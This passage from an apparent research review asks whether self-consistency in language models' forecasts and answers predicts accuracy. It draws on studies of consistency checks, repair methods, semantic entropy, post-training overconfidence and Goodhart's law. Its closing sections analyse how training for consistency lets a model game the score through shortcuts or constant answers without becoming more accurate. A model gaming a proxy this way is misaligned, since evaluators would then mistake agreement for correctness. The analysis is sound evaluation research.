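Such a high figure may be partly due to the task. Daily returns are very hard to predict, so a forecaster can do little better than state how often each range usually occurs. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who did exactly that would have a Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14 events, near the middle of the models' scores. The models therefore seem to have had similar information about the next day. With so little information available, stating careless probabilities is one of the main ways to lose accuracy, so we would expect incoherence and error to rise together. For Mistral Small 3.2, the dominance theorem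 implies that the best coherent adjustment would lower the Brier score by at least 0.003, a noticeable part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models. The link could be weaker for elections or wars, where forecasters differ more in what they know.

Andrews and Sarkar also note that the training data of several models extend past the forecast dates. Memorisation alone could create a correlation, because a model that had memorised the outcomes would be perfectly coherent and perfectly accurate. But it probably explains little of the result, because a model that had memorised many outcomes would have a far better Brier score than 0.197.

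A model's coherence also depends on how the researchers ask the questions. When they put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one query, its incoherence almost vanished. When they added a remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%", incoherence rose sharply. Repeating the questions and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. A consistency score therefore depends on both the model and the way of asking, and Andrews and Sarkar have not shown that their ranking of models would stay the same if the questions' format changed.

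### Nine research agents

The other study, *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, comes from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems. It compares nine agents, each of which reads dozens of web pages before making a forecast. The study is undated, but it treats Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as new. The agents all answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. They searched a copy of the web frozen at an earlier date so that they couldn't look up the answers.

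FutureSearch argues that checks such as negation catch only very bad forecasters, because the best agents rarely fail them. Its own measure covers forecasts that are logically compatible but implausible together. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that Russia invades Austria. These forecasts don't violate the laws of probability, but they imply that if Russia invades another European country, there is a seven-in-eight chance that it invades Austria.

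A reviewing model looks for such conflicts in an agent's answers and revises the forecasts. It works in date order, so no revision draws on later questions. The consistency score is the average change per question, in percentage points. The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, had an average change of 0.96 points and was also the most accurate. The least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, had an average change of 2.04 points and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

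The sample has only nine agents, and some are variants of the same model, so the true correlation could be much lower. The result for Opus 5 is also less certain than the others, because its training data run to May 2026, close to the dates of the forecasts. FutureSearch ran several tests for leaked outcomes and found none.

### Telling more forecasters apart

Consistency scores distinguish more pairs of forecasters than Brier scores do. In FutureSearch's study, the consistency score separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents with statistical confidence, and the Brier score separated 22. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, the consistency score separated 101 of the 105 pairs, and the Brier score separated 32.

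Luck affects every Brier score. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70% chance still scores badly in the 30% of cases where it does not happen, and this averages out only over many questions. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many questions. Even with 1,430 questions, FutureSearch could not separate the four agents behind Opus 5, whose Brier scores were within 0.004 of each other. A consistency score does not use outcomes, so it avoids this source of noise.

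But a precise measurement of consistency is not a precise measurement of accuracy, even though the two may be correlated. When two forecasters have clearly different consistency scores but indistinguishable Brier scores, it is still unknown which is more accurate. Only more outcomes could show whether consistency ranks such pairs correctly. The two measures agree most clearly on large differences, such as Opus 5's lead over the other agents, where an evaluator has less need of a second measure.

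Consistency scores would be most useful for forecasts about the distant future. An evaluator can test a model on last month's events if its training data stop earlier. But to grade a ten-year forecast today, she would need a model whose training data stop ten years ago, and no current model's do. Paleka and colleagues have therefore published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by or in 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about stock returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, and found that its answers allowed guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day.

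FutureSearch calls consistency the best signal available today for long horizons, since it is calculated the same way for 30-day and 30-year questions. However, the correlations with accuracy all come from questions that resolved within days or months. FutureSearch also argues that consistent but wrong forecasts take effort, because many individually reasonable forecasts would have to be wrong in a coordinated direction. But a shared assumption can produce such errors without any effort. A model that overestimates the speed of technological change will tend to predict robots, fusion power and new drugs too early. This error may barely affect forecasts for next month, but it could badly distort those for the next decade.

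### Repair by arithmetic

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, it is natural to try to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. The trader's new prices suggest how. Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster, which handles each question in four steps:

1. It generates related questions, such as the negation of the original.
2. It asks an ordinary model, here GPT-4o mini, for a forecast on each of them separately.
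3. It computes the consistent prices that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against these forecasts.
4. It returns the new price of the original question as its forecast.

When two wordings of one question get different forecasts, the repair replaces both with their average on a log-odds scale. Forecasts of 70% and 40%, for example, both become 55.5%.

The resulting forecaster is not automatically consistent. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. ArbitrageForecaster will combine 50% with 60% and answer about 55% to the original question, but it will combine 60% with 70% and answer about 65% to the reworded one. To reduce this inconsistency, the researchers applied the repair repeatedly, up to four times. With all ten checks, one round takes 49 model calls per question, and they estimated that four rounds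 would cost about $2,500 per question even with a cheap model. They tested only a few combinations of checks.

The table shows their results on the news questions after four rounds. The violations are average guaranteed profits.

| Checks used for the repair | Violation of those checks, before and after | Average violation over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
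| Negation | 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 to 0.003, and 0.013 to 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every repair improved consistency on the checks it used, but the negation repair made the forecasts less consistent overall. Violations of the conditional check rose from 0.062 to 0.131, and the share of failures on the "and" check rose from 20% to 65%. The Brier score also worsened. Overall consistency and the Brier score both improved with the paraphrase and expected-evidence repairs.

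The researchers conclude that the repair does not reliably help accuracy or other checks. That is fair, since they tested a single model and two of the four repairs made it less accurate. The results were mixed, though, and in three of the four cases accuracy moved in the same direction as overall consistency. The exception was the combined repair, which left overall consistency almost unchanged but worsened the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.202.

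A repair can reduce accuracy despite the theorem because the theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total score over all the related questions, whereas the researchers graded only the forecast for the original question. Suppose a model gives 80% to an event and 50% to its negation, and the event happens. The repair changes these forecasts to 67% and 33%. The total squared error falls from 0.29 to 0.22 because the forecast for the negation improves, but the error on the original question rises from 0.04 to 0.11. After one round of the negation repair, GPT-4o mini's Brier score had already risen to 0.204, which suggests that the model is worse at forecasting negated questions than the originals.

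The paraphrase repair averages the answers to several wordings of the same question. If rewording adds random error but does not make the answers worse on average, their average should be more accurate than a typical single answer. The researchers had hoped the expected-evidence repair would help because it brings in other events that bear on the question.

A second test of arithmetic repair had the opposite pattern. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) applied a similar adjustment to a small model's probabilities for factual statements, such as comparisons of the heights of mountains. The test used 206 pairs, each either a statement and its negation or two versions of the same statement. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on the negation pairs and fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on the others. The samples are small, and the fall could be chance.

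Even so, the two studies together suggest that no type of check inherently helps or harms accuracy. The effect of a repair depends on which of the conflicting answers is better, which can't be determined from the conflict alone. An arithmetic method has to split the correction between the answers by a fixed rule.

### Repair by a reviewing model

FutureSearch's reviewing model does not follow a fixed rule. In the Austria example, a sensible revision raises the 8% for any invasion a little and lowers the 7% for Austria a lot. When FutureSearch graded the revised forecasts against the outcomes, all nine agents had better Brier scores than before. The improvement was statistically significant for four of them:

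- 0.0031 for Claude Sonnet 5
- 0.0027 for GPT-5.5
- 0.0026 for GPT-5.6 Sol
- 0.0017 for a second version of the GPT-5.5 agent

The other five gains were between 0.0003 and 0.0014, too small to distinguish from chance. All the gains were small compared with the changes of 0.01 to 0.02 in the ArbitrageForecaster tests, but 0.003 is about the gap between second and fourth place on FutureSearch's leaderboard. For the forecasts that the reviewer changed, the average gain was 0.0048. Less consistent agents tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

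This is the best evidence that repairing inconsistencies can make forecasts more accurate, but the gain may not have come from consistency. FutureSearch says that noticing that the Austrian forecast is too high requires "no forecasting talent at all", but it does require some knowledge of Austria, Russia and the countries between them. An arithmetic method would not change either number, because the two are already coherent. The reviewer may therefore improve a forecast either by reconciling it with the agent's other forecasts or by adding knowledge that the agent lacked or did not use.

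The same doubt applies to the consistency score, which is the size of the reviewer's changes. If the reviewing model is a good forecaster, it will change an agent's forecasts less when the agent already makes similar ones. The score would then partly measure agreement with a good forecaster, which we would expect to correlate with accuracy even if the agent's forecasts were unrelated to one another. This would also explain why the weaker agents gained more, since a reviewer that forecasts well has more to correct.

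A control experiment could separate the two effects by having the same model review each forecast without seeing the agent's other forecasts. Any further gain from reviewing the forecasts together would be due to consistency. FutureSearch's study reports no such comparison. The nine improvements are also not independent confirmations, because the agents answered the same questions and went through the same review process.

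The source of the gain may not matter to someone who only wants better forecasts, but it matters a great deal to an evaluator who wants to use consistency where nobody knows the answers, because a reviewer may lack the same knowledge that the agent lacks. FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result, since the repair is a step in its own forecasting method, but it reports the weaker results, including the five gains that are within the noise. It says it also publishes its analysis code, with corrections to eight revisions in which the reviewer reached one number in its reasoning and recorded another.

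### Training on a consistency score

A developer could also use the score in training, so that the model learns to give consistent forecasts in the first place. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the guaranteed betting profit as a penalty. This penalty can be calculated quickly without knowing any outcomes, and it is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent. Andrews stresses that it can only complement other training signals, since a model's beliefs can be coherent and still be terrible.

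Some evidence supports the reverse effect, in which training for accuracy improves consistency. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions and found fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, although the training did not target them. This fits the idea that better knowledge of the world makes a model both more accurate and more consistent. Andrews also mentions that Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed adding consistency rewards when training forecasters, and that Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced one kind of incoherence by training against it directly.

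Dragonevskiy trained small models with a betting penalty and measured the effect on their accuracy, using statements of fact rather than forecasts. One group of models, with 1.5 billion parameters each, learned only from statements whose truth was known. Another group had the same training plus a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee from a statement and its negation, or from the same statement in two formats. The penalty cut the typical profit on negations from 0.331 to 0.003, but average accuracy on new facts was 79% with the penalty and 86% without it.

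Two of the four runs in this average did about as well as the models without the penalty. The other two became consistent by giving probabilities that no longer tracked the truth, and they did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that models that failed this way either gave every statement a probability of about 50% or gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the facts.

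In another experiment, Dragonevskiy added a second penalty, the squared error on statements whose truth was known. Over ten runs, accuracy on new facts averaged 85%, compared with 83% for models trained without either penalty, and the profit on negations stayed close to zero. Eight of the ten runs met the study's standard for stability. The remedy depended on known answers, which people lack when they most want to rely on consistency.

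These results come from a single author, have not been peer reviewed, and are based on models far smaller than current forecasting systems. But they fit Paleka and colleagues' warning that a model trained on consistency could learn to score well on it without forecasting any better.

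## Question answering: agreement across repeated samples and rewordings

Studies of forecasting have to wait for outcomes, and they have compared only a dozen or so forecasters at a time. Researchers can grade a model immediately on questions with known answers, so they have compared agreement with accuracy over tens of thousands of questions, both across models and across a single model's answers.

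### Comparing models across rewordings

Lunardi and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.79 among larger models and −0.51 among smaller ones, used almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six tests. GPT-4o mini reworded each question five times, and the options stayed in the same order. The researchers took each model's most probable choice, so random sampling did not affect the answers. Depending on the test, a model on average chose the same option in all six versions for 70% to 85% of the questions. Rewording lowered most models' accuracy but hardly changed their ranking.

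The most accurate models were among the most consistent, but so were some of the least accurate. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question, but add that this does not explain why the models that repeat their answers most are also wrong most often. The explanation may be the six models that seem to have picked the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent but right only about a quarter of the time. They make up about a quarter of the smaller models and may be enough to produce the negative correlation on their own.

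The correlation of 0.79 may also be misleading, because each data point is one model's result on one test. The larger models all scored lower on RACE, a reading test, than on SciQ, a science test, and models in general were less consistent on RACE. Differences in difficulty between tests therefore raise the correlation, even if more consistent models are no more accurate on any given test.

Two earlier studies found almost no link. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. One asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. They collected about 4,000 rewordings of the questions and measured how closely a model's answers agreed in meaning. For OPT-2.7B, a small open model, the correlations between consistency and accuracy ranged from about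 −0.25 to 0.1.

The researchers also compared models of different sizes. One consistency score rose from 28 for the smallest OPT model to 38 for OPT-2.7B, while one accuracy score fell from 50 to 44. GPT-3, which is far larger, scored highest on both, but they tested it on only 100 questions.

We would expect a weak or negative link between consistency and correctness on questions like these. A model that has learned more from human writing may have learned its misconceptions better too, and so repeat them more reliably. The two accuracy scores were also crude, since they measured how closely an answer resembled a reference answer. Their correlation with each other was only 0.48, and noise of this kind would hide part of any real link.

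Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, repeated the work with stronger models and again concluded that consistency and accuracy do not correlate. But for text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, their main consistency score correlated at 0.11 with one accuracy score and 0.44 with the other. The second correlation is moderate, so the conclusion depends on the measure of accuracy.

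They also tried to make the models more consistent by showing each model several of its own answers and asking it to choose the best. With text-davinci-003, agreement across rewordings rose from 54% to 89%, but one accuracy score fell by 1.1 points and the other rose by 1.6. With StableVicuna-13B, agreement fell from 39% to 16%, while one accuracy score rose from 43 to 63. As with the repaired forecasts, a large change in consistency did not come with a matching change in accuracy.

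### How a definition can create the correlation

Some researchers count a model's answers to two related questions as consistent only if both are correct. They often use this definition for nearly identical questions with different answers, such as which of two plant genera has more species and which has fewer. Johnson and Marasović (2023) explain in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* that accuracy arithmetically limits consistency under this definition.

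Suppose a test consists of ten questions in five pairs, and a model answers eight of the ten correctly. If both mistakes fall in the same pair, four of the five pairs are consistent. If they fall in different pairs, three are. No other result is possible. In general, with *n* pairs and *a* correct answers,

fewest consistent pairs = *a* − *n*, or 0 if this is negative

most consistent pairs = *a*/2, rounded down

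Consistency therefore rises with accuracy even if a model's correct answers fall at random across the pairs. The share of consistent pairs is then roughly the square of the model's accuracy, so a model with 50% accuracy will be consistent on about 25% of pairs and one with 90% accuracy on about 81%. Across many such models, consistency and accuracy would correlate almost perfectly, but we would learn nothing from the correlation that we did not already know from their accuracy.

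Johnson and Marasović propose relative consistency, which compares a model with imaginary models of the same accuracy. In the example, there are 45 ways to choose which eight of the ten questions the model gets right. Of these, 40 give three consistent pairs and five give four. A model with three consistent pairs is at least as consistent as 40 of the 45 arrangements, so its relative consistency is 89%. A model with four has a relative consistency of 100%, because no arrangement of eight correct answers gives more consistent pairs.

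When they applied the measure to published results, they found two models that were each consistent on about 17% of pairs. One of them, which analysed the grammar of sentences, had an accuracy of 55% and a relative consistency close to zero. The other, which answered questions about short passages, had an accuracy of only 40% but a relative consistency of 98%. The second model got fewer answers right, but its correct answers fell in the same pairs more often than chance would predict.

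The calculation assumes that all questions are equally difficult, but Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that difficulty varies. Two questions about the same passage are likely to be similarly hard, so a model will tend to get both right or both wrong even if its reasoning is inconsistent. A high relative consistency is therefore weaker evidence of consistent reasoning than it appears.

Lunardi and colleagues avoid the upper limit because they count a repeated wrong choice as consistent. But high accuracy still guarantees some consistency. If a model is right 95% of the time on each of six versions of a question, it gets at least one version wrong on at most 30% of questions, so it must make the same choice on all six versions of at least 70%. If it is right only 60% of the time, there is no such minimum. Part of the positive correlation among accurate models may therefore follow from arithmetic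 alone.

### Voting and semantic entropy

Researchers who study a single model ask whether agreement can pick out the correct answers. The best-known method is majority voting. In the version Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model reasons step by step before each answer, and the vote counts only the final answers. The gain in accuracy may be small. When Lunardi and colleagues had models reason five times and vote, accuracy typically rose by less than 3% over answering directly, and some models could not follow the procedure reliably.

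Voting works best when software can easily tell whether two answers are the same, as with numbers. A model may otherwise word the same answer in many ways. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024, deals with this by comparing meanings. It measures how widely the meanings of the sampled answers are spread:

1. Sample about ten answers to one question.
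2. Use a language model to test whether each answer implies the other, and group together those that do.
3. Calculate the share *p* of the answers that fall in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy, which is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the groups.

If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. It is about 1.16 if seven mean one thing, two another and one a third, and 3.32 if all ten differ in meaning. An evaluator treats high entropy as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

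Researchers usually grade such a warning signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and a useless one has 0.5. Below 0.5, the signal tends to give right answers higher warning scores than wrong ones.

### Errors that recur in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that checking for agreement cannot detect. They took a model's most probable answer to a question and sampled 15 more at a moderate temperature. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent if the answers varied.

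They counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

This changes how useful agreement is. The table illustrates the change with invented results for a small and a large model on 1,000 questions.

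| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time, right | 450 | 800 |
| Same answer every time, wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Answers vary, right | 150 | 50 |
| Answers vary, wrong | 300 | 50 |

An evaluator who checks every answer that varies will catch 75% of the small model's errors but only 33% of the large model's. Yet answers that never vary are right 82% of the time for the small model and 89% of the time for the large one. As models improve in this way, a consistent answer can become more likely to be right even as checking the inconsistent ones catches a smaller share of the errors.

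Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector on four models with between 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The first uses the average probability of the tokens in the answer. The second prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true. The third is semantic entropy, and the fourth is a probe, a small network trained on graded answers to recognise errors from the model's internal activity. The table shows the range of AUROC values across the four models and two sets of questions.

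| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition. The researchers selected errors that the model repeats every time, so their entropy is close to zero, and right answers can hardly score lower. The decline of the other detectors is more informative, because their scores do not depend on agreement between samples. A wrong answer that a model always repeats seems to resemble a right answer in other ways too. The probe did best, but it needs known answers for training, and its AUROC on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when the researchers trained it on one set of questions and tested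 it on the other.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors because different models often make different ones. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's internal activity. Combining the two probes improved detection for all four models.

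Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they did not establish the cause. Lack of knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. *HACK* (2025) examined errors on questions where the model seemed to know the right answer. The model was highly certain of its wrong answer in 9% to 43% of these errors, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

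### The effect of ordinary post-training

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Post-training may make a model's answers more uniform even if nobody rewards agreement. In an example from *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version make the same mistake on a medical question. When the researchers change the prompt, the base model's answer varies, but the instruction-tuned model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

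A model's agreement rate matches its accuracy if the model is calibrated, and several studies have found that training on human preferences makes calibration worse. These findings already gave reason to expect that post-training would make agreement a weaker sign of correctness. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reviews the studies but warns that they define calibration in different ways.

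Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as near-certain if the typical probability of its tokens was at least 95%. Each base model gave between 38 and 104 near-certain wrong answers, while each instruction-tuned model gave between 560 and 2,061.

These counts exaggerate the change, because the instruction-tuned models also gave more near-certain right answers. The share of near-certain answers that were wrong is a fairer measure, and by the study's counts it rose from 3% or 4% in the base models to between 11% and 26% in the instruction-tuned ones.

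The researchers also followed one Llama model through three stages of post-training. The first stage trained it on example answers, the second on people's preferences between answers, and the third with rewards for answers that software could check.

| Stage | Near-certain wrong answers | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| After example answers | 258 | 8% |
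| After preferences | 621 | 12% |
| After checkable rewards | 852 | 13% |

The increase at the last stage occurred even though the rewards there depended on correctness. Rewarding a model for correct answers to one set of questions can apparently make it more certain of its wrong answers to another.

The prompt format explains part of the change. Without the usual chat format, one instruction-tuned model, Mistral-7B, made 864 near-certain errors instead of 1,630, but its base model made only 63. In a separate experiment, the researchers continued training Mistral-7B on preferences. Near-certain errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the data to 2,409 after eight, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. This is better evidence that the training itself is responsible, because only the amount of training differed.

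Token probability is closely related to agreement between samples, though the two are not the same. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 0.7, about 68% of Mistral-7B's near-certain errors recurred. At a temperature of 1, 44% recurred, but agreement was still barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55). In an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, voting over ten samples removed only 6.8% of the near-certain errors.

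Huang and colleagues' most striking result is that the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones. The 0.51 probably describes only near-certain errors, for which semantic entropy is bound to do badly. If it held for all errors, post-training would have made agreement almost worthless as a sign of correctness. An AUROC for all errors is an average of the values for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. Tan and colleagues tested models of similar size and found values of about 0.45 for self-consistent errors and 0.9 for the rest. For the average to be 0.51, nearly nine in ten errors would have to be self-consistent, but in Huang and colleagues' main results only 5% to 16% of the instruction-tuned models' errors were near-certain.

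The study also reports contradictory accuracy results. In the main results, all five instruction-tuned models are less accurate than their base models. In the appendix, which breaks down the results for nearly the same models by question set, the instruction-tuned models are more accurate. It is therefore unclear whether post-training made the models less accurate and more certain, or more accurate but with more near-certain errors. The basic finding that near-certain errors increased appears in both sets of results, but the study is a preprint and its exact figures need checking.

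Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and counted how often all ten had the same meaning. For Qwen3-14B, all ten matched on 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the instruction-tuned one. On such questions, agreement cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, because every answer gets the same agreement score. Token probabilities still gave a weak signal of correctness, with an AUROC of 0.60.

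The effect was much smaller in other models. All ten answers had the same meaning on 5.5% of questions for a small Llama model, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for a model from the Tulu 3 family. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues, who found large increases in near-certain errors in Mistral-7B and a Tulu 3 model, but the two studies used different questions and measured different things. Huang and colleagues asked for a single name, while TruthfulQA questions invite whole sentences, which leave more room for differences in meaning.

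Post-training that makes answers more uniform could also make agreement more informative, if it made right answers uniform and left wrong ones scattered. Testing this requires comparing how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones across all questions, before and after post-training. Among these studies, Huang and colleagues' pair of AUROC values comes closest to this comparison, but it is unclear which questions the values cover.

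The differences between model families may come from the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examined 13 models from the Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks. Two branches of the family went through the same sequence of training methods with different data and lost different amounts of diversity in their answers. A result for one family may therefore not apply to another, even if the developers used the same methods.

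Agreement was still a strong signal of correctness in Zhang and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two more recent models that have had extensive post-training. The companies have not released the base versions, so outside researchers cannot measure whether the signal was stronger before post-training.

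## Why the correlation can disappear once consistency is the target

More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but Paleka and colleagues did not reliably make a forecaster more accurate by repairing its inconsistencies. Both findings make sense if consistency and accuracy have a common cause that such repairs can leave unchanged.

### Ability and shortcuts

A model with greater ability in a subject gets more answers right. It also contradicts itself less, because fewer of its answers are guesses and true answers can't conflict. Ability therefore raises both consistency and accuracy, and the two correlate across models even if neither affects the other.

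A model can become more consistent in many other ways. A developer can lower the temperature, store the first reply to each question, or have the model calculate the chance that an event won't happen by subtracting the chance that it will from 100%. None of these shortcuts requires the model's answers to be more accurate. If a training process measures only consistency, a shortcut earns the same score as a gain in ability that raises consistency by the same amount, and the shortcut may be much easier to find.

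A simple illustration shows what shortcuts do to the correlation. Suppose that across a group of models

accuracy = ability

consistency = ability + shortcut

where ability has a standard deviation of 1, and the shortcut is independent of ability and has a standard deviation of *s*. The correlation between consistency and accuracy is then 1/√(1 + *s*²).

Before developers train for consistency, models may differ only slightly in their shortcuts. If *s* is 0.3, the correlation is about 0.96. Once some developers train for consistency, by different methods and to different degrees, shortcuts may vary far more than ability does. If *s* is 3, the correlation is about 0.32. The correlation falls even though no model has become less accurate, because most differences in consistency now come from shortcuts.

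Choosing a consistent model still helps. On average, the most consistent of 100 models has an ability 2.4 standard deviations above the mean if *s* is 0.3, and 0.8 above it if *s* is 3. But if a developer raises a model's shortcut by 2, the model's consistency rises by 2 and its accuracy stays the same.

### The most consistent models

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study it with a proxy that equals the goal plus a discrepancy, as in the illustration. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation among cases above a cut-off falls towards zero as the cut-off rises, but the average value of the goal keeps rising. They call this outcome benign. With *s* at 0.3, the correlation drops from 0.96 across all models to about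 0.72 among the most consistent 1%, so consistency is less useful for comparing those models with one another.

The outcome is worse if models that rely more on shortcuts tend to have less ability. Suppose *s* is 3 and the correlation between shortcut and ability is −0.5. The correlation between consistency and accuracy is then −0.19, and choosing a more consistent model lowers the expected accuracy. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case from their benign result by assuming that the goal varies more than the discrepancy.

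Rare but very large gaps between the measure and the goal are another danger. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) explains that the correlation among the top scores turns negative if extreme gaps are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal. Consistency may well have such gaps, because a model that gives the same answer to every question scores 100% for consistency, whether or not that answer is correct.

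Suppose that one in every 100 candidate models is useless but more consistent than any useful model. If an evaluator picks the most consistent of ten candidates, her choice will probably improve accuracy, with about a 10% chance that she picks a useless model. If she picks the most consistent of 500, that chance rises to over 99%.

### Sharpening one model's answers

Training changes a single model's answers, so suppose one calibrated model faces a set of questions with two possible answers each. On every question, it gives one answer with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. The more likely answer is right on 60% of the questions. Two samples on the same question agree 52% of the time, and a single sample is right 52% of the time, since agreement equals accuracy for a calibrated model.

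A majority-vote reward makes the favourite more probable. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) derive the size of this effect for a common form of training that penalises the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. Fully optimising one round's reward under this penalty would multiply the favourite's odds by a fixed factor, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. Actual updates achieve only part of this increase. The table shows how the illustration changes as the odds double repeatedly.

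| Doublings of the odds | Probability of the favourite | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

He et al. prove that the probability of the model's favourite answer approaches 1 if the favourite never changes and every update makes it more probable. Accuracy then rises by eight percentage points, but agreement rises by 48. An evaluator who estimated accuracy from agreement would conclude that the model was always right.

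### Three ways for the measure to fail

Training can push consistency to its maximum on every question, so that it no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Before training, a sample that matched the majority answer was right 60% of the time, and one that differed was right 40% of the time. After training, every sample matches. Agreement also stops separating easy questions from hard ones. Suppose that, before training, the model gave the majority answer with probability 0.9 on a second set of questions. Two samples would then have agreed 82% of the time on that set and 52% on the first. After full sharpening, they agree every time on both sets, although the answers are right on 90% of the second set and only 60% of the first.

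Training can also strengthen wrong favourites. On the 40% of questions where the favourite is wrong, the chance of a right answer falls from 0.4 to zero. Average accuracy rises only because the favourite is right more often than wrong. If it were right on just 45% of questions, the same training would lower accuracy from 49% to 45%.

With two possible answers, full sharpening raises accuracy whenever the favourite is right more than half the time, so even a badly calibrated model can gain. For example, the overconfident model from the discussion of calibration would improve from 58% to 60%.

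In these examples the favourites never change, but in practice training on one question can alter the answers to others. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that majority answers grew less accurate during training, before the model's performance fell sharply. When the researchers left the wrong majority answers out of the training signal, performance stayed stable. This is good evidence that the wrong favourites caused most of the decline, although leaving out all the wrong answers requires knowing the right ones.

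Finally, the model can give the same answer to every question. If the questions in the illustration are yes-or-no and half of the true answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" has perfect agreement and an accuracy of 50%, which is lower than the 52% it started with. If the answers are numbers, a constant answer will almost always be wrong. In training reported by He and colleagues, accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

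Saturation can happen without accuracy falling, so a developer who tests the model and finds that it has improved may overlook that agreement is no longer a warning signal.

### Goodhart's law applied to consistency

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy. The table applies them to consistency.

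| Variant | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses a large gap between score and goal | The most consistent of 100 models has a large shortcut as well as high ability |
| Extremal | A relation that holds for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones | Many of the models with perfect consistency give constant answers |
| Causal | Someone changes the score in a way that does not change the goal | A developer stores the first reply to each question |
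| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | A company knows that buyers compare consistency scores, and raises its own as cheaply as it can |

The regressional effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, but it is not always harmful. In the first illustration, it only makes the chosen model less able than its consistency suggests.

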